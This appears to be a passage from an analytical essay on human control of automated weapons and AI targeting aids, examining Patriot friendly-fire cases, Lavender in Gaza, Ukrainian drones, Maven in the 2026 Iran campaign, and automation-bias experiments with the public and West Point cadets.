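A Patriot battery fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, whereas in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Army air defence, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to misidentify a target. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step.

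During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado with a crew of two. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed a failure in the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The British Ministry of Defence also suspected the transponder, but according to Flight International (2004) it also faulted how the Americans operated the Patriot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radar. The ministry thought the criteria for that classification were too loose and that the new crew should have had better training.

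It is unclear how much the crew decided. In both accounts, the crew fired in self-defence. The ministry also said the battery was in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment had not arrived, which probably means only that it was working without its headquarters. But Hawley implies that batteries were using the automatic mode at that stage of the war. If this one was, the crew may have just let the shot go ahead.

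In the second, clearer case, commanders kept their launchers on standby after losing the Tornado so that someone would check again before anything fired. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. According to Central Command's summary, in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and headquarters wrongly designated its path as a missile track. On Hawley's account, the officer's order caused the pilot's death although the officer had not decided to attack anything.

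An Army board recommended reprimanding this officer for not aborting the missile in flight, so Horowitz's remark that nobody was held personally accountable needs some qualification. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 allied flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft alongside the nine missiles. The Board still judged the defence against missiles a substantial success, but it wanted operators to have more control. The U.S. Army Research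 Laboratory called the friendly fire rate of 18% of engagements unacceptable.

Hawley doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably, because they have to stay alert while nothing happens and then grasp a confusing situation at once. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American rules required "positive human control", but Hawley says this could mean little more than having someone present at the console. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. His evidence suggests that the power to veto a machine's attacks gives people much less control in practice than it appears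 to.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call described Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Common Dreams, the journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. A related system, the Gospel, marks buildings rather than people. Both are decision-support systems because a person authorises each strike, even if that person spends little time on the decision.

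According to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without thoroughly checking why someone was on them or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The extract also says that officers did this knowing that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

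If the figures are right and apply to the whole list, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. About 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught any women among these, but not a man with only a loose connection to an armed group. These totals are only illustrative because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

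According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army replied that the computer's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. It did not deny that Lavender existed. Its reply is compatible with much of what the officers said, because someone who glances at a name for 20 seconds before approving a strike has still made the decision. The dispute is about how much thought went into these decisions.

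*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early accounts of targeting decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, it says the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because the officers are anonymous. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not fully independent confirmation.

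If Kahn and her colleagues are right, the most important human decision may have been where to set the threshold. In a hypothetical example, software gives every man a score from 0 to 100, and a commander tells her officers to act on scores above 80 instead of 90. She has accepted more mistakes in return for more targets, without considering any of the men individually. Her officers might then spend an hour on each name and still approve most of those that score above 80.

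### Drones in Ukraine that lose their link

Ukraine also uses decision-support systems. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine data from battlefield sensors and make recommendations. Some small attack drones in that war are harder to classify. A pilot steers the drone by radio while watching its camera feed, but jamming often cuts the link during the last part of the flight. Manufacturers have therefore added software that keeps the drone on its target after the picture disappears.

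If the pilot picks a particular vehicle or man and the drone only follows that target, a person has selected the target and the drone is not an AWS. It resembles the air-to-air missile in Horowitz's semi-autonomous category. If the drone loses that target and attacks the next thing that matches a profile, it is an AWS. A bystander could not tell which had happened, as Baker warned about weapons with two modes.

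Even in the first case, the pilot can no longer call off the attack once the link fails. Suppose it fails when the drone is 400 metres from a soldier and flying at 20 metres per second. The soldier could throw down his rifle during the next 20 seconds, and the pilot could neither see it nor call the drone back. The same is true of a shell in flight, but the pilot might have chosen the drone because it let her watch the soldier until impact.

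Good public evidence on how these drones perform is scarce. Much of what people know comes from the companies that sell them and the armies that use them. Pilots often cannot say what a drone did after the link failed, because the camera feed ended at the same moment and the drone then blew up. Claims about how often these drones hit the wrong person are therefore hard to confirm or refute.

### The bombing of Iran in 2026

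The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform powered by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) traces the first-day figure to the Washington Post. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven gave commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. They also note that, before the war, 20 people using Maven in an Army corps had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

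A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each target because many can work at once and planners choose many fixed targets before a war begins. If one reviewer spent half an hour on each target, a thousand would take 500 hours, which about 60 people could manage in a working day. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely performed as programmed but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. This is an informed opinion and does not establish how long anyone spent on a target.

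Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Even if every target is lawful, software that finds more of them will lead to more deaths unless somebody asks whether each attack is necessary.

During the campaign, an American missile struck an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who attributed the strike to human error, although many observers had suspected AI. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers normally check a target again in the last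 day or two before a strike. Newer satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers could have asked for software to compare these with older images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. That is plausible for software that searches widely, but software that relied on the same outdated database would probably have repeated the error. Jagran's *ईरान-अमेरिका युद्ध* (2026) later reported that an inquiry had blamed both old information and excessive reliance on AI. The two accounts agree about the old information, but their disagreement about the software remains unresolved. Lawmakers' questions to the Pentagon were still unanswered in March, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone,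 2026).

A human decision about a target protects the people there only if whoever makes it knows they are there. If Albergotti's sources are right, analysts, lawyers and reviewers had opportunities to consider this target, but they were judging a site on a list, and none of them knew there were children in the building.

### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten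 rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right. The main measure was how often participants changed their answer.

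People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice about a choice between two answers should contradict a person's first answer about half the time. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that people learn its limits as they gain more. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

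The experiment has an important weakness as a measure of bias, because switching includes accepting good advice as well as bad. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who knows she is guessing may reasonably follow an adviser. The participants were also members of the public doing a single task, with no lives at stake.

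Kahn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To isolate bias, they looked only at easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer on their own.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 236 | 702 |
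| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, even after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' better practice scores. They also responded to evidence of reliability, switching their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing.

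The last row may mostly reflect cadets keeping answers that were already right, rather than algorithm aversion, as Kahn and colleagues interpret it. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to count nearly all of them, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then appear to have rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

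Rejecting a machine's good advice can kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the *USS Vincennes* correctly identified the airliner that the ship shot down in 1988, but the crew overrode the system.

The results give some reason to think that training helps, but do not prove that it caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers who knew more about AI to begin with, and the public had taken part three years earlier. Cadets are also students, so experienced officers under fire might behave differently.

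The experiments also differ from practice in two important ways. Participants formed their own view before they received advice, whereas an officer using Lavender starts with the machine's suggestion. Participants could also go wrong only by accepting bad advice, so the experiments did not test whether people notice that a machine is about to make a mistake, as a person supervising a Patriot in automatic mode must.

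Reviewers may check less carefully as software becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If an officer approves 20 targets a day and the software is wrong about one in a thousand, she will encounter a mistake about once every 50 days, and by then she may have stopped looking for them. Someone who cares only about accuracy might accept that, but it is a serious problem for people who believe that everyone targeted is owed an individual judgement, because reviewers may stop making those judgements once the software becomes reliable.

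### Approving a target without judging him

An officer who checks only that a target is male before approving a strike has caused his death and can be held responsible for it, but she has hardly judged whether to kill him. If Nagel is right that an attacker must direct her act at someone as a subject, it is difficult to see how the officer could have done so in 20 seconds with a name on a list. She also has not made the considered human judgement that Asaro demands.

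A hurried officer does better by the accounts of Eggert and of Skerker and colleagues, which depend on what the attacker is capable of, because she still has a conscience even if she never uses it. Anyone who finds this unsatisfactory has to ask that she actually make a judgement, with the time and information it requires, which most armies at war would find hard to provide.

This inference is limited because the Lavender reports, if true, show only how one army worked during one period, and the cadets' results suggest that people can learn to check more carefully. People can also approve a target list without much thought when it is compiled by hand. The evidence does not show whether armies should improve human approval or abandon it. An opponent of AWS can argue that commanders must give reviewers more time, while a supporter can argue that nobody loses anything when a cursory approval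 is removed.

### Whether systematic killing wears down restraint

Working through long lists of targets may also change human reviewers. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) answer the claim that machines will fight more morally because they feel no anger or fear by pointing out that some of the worst killing in history was systematic. According to Utrecht University's summary, they draw a comparison with how the Nazis classified human beings. As targeting becomes a computerised routine, those who carry it out feel less authority and responsibility and come to see the people on the other side as objects without rights.

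*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) develops the argument with the idea of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements because they stop making them. Hawley notes that operators who rely on automation can similarly lose basic proficiency in controlling the system themselves. Moral judgement plausibly needs practice too, but Hawley's evidence concerns operating equipment, not restraint in killing.

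One reply is that people took part at every stage of the atrocities in this history. Clerks, guards and officers could all have recognised their victims as people, and most carried on. In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller questioned the idea of "the human" behind critiques of autonomous weapons, and Schwarz and Renic responded to him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). The victims of genocide were also mostly people whom no army may attack, so a weapon that could never fire on a protected person could not have been used to kill them.

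But whoever controls the program decides whom the weapon may attack. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes the writer Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's view that engineers could program autonomous weapons never to break the laws of war. A murderous government could program them to break those laws, and unlike some soldiers, the weapons would not refuse. This is a strong reason to fear the weapons in the wrong hands. It is less clear that this gives the 91 a complaint against an officer who programs her weapons to spare everyone the law protects.

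The claim about restraint may apply better to decision support than to autonomous weapons. Approving a hundred names a day may well harden an officer. An autonomous weapon removes her from the approval step, leaving only the commander who launches it. Researchers could test the claim by following reviewers over several months and measuring whether they refuse fewer doubtful targets. The testimony about Lavender fits the claim, but haste, orders or anger early in a war could explain it equally well.

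### Why armies cannot show that a machine never errs

The public knows much about the Patriot incidents because the dead were allies. Two governments investigated, and nobody disputed that the airmen were on the same side as the battery, though the Defense Science Board's full report remains secret. When the dead are enemies or foreign civilians, the attacking army usually holds the targeting records, while the families and the enemy know more about who died. Each side has reasons to distort the facts, and they may disagree about whether a dead man was a fighter.

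The figures that do become public are hard to interpret. Livingstone cites a figure of roughly 60% for Maven's identification of targets. As in the valley, the figure means little unless we know what the software was looking for and how many other things were in view. Even if Lavender's 10% figure is right, correctly marking a man as a member of an armed group does not show that he was still taking part in the fighting, or that a strike would not kill too many of the people around him.

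Perfection would be especially hard to confirm. If independent investigators checked 300 strikes by a machine that erred in 1% of them on average, there would still be about a 5% chance that they found no mistakes. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 strikes without a mistake, more than twice the 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war. They would also have to assume that the machine would face similar conditions in the next war.

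A machine that discriminates perfectly may still be possible. A weapon's performance is easier to check in narrow settings. The Defense Science Board, for example, could confirm eight of the Patriot's nine successes against missiles because other sensors had observed them. But nobody has comparable evidence for a weapon that targets people, who can surrender, be wounded or turn out to be civilians. The perfect-discrimination case therefore remains a thought experiment, and a government that used it to defend a real weapon would be assuming a performance record that no army has.
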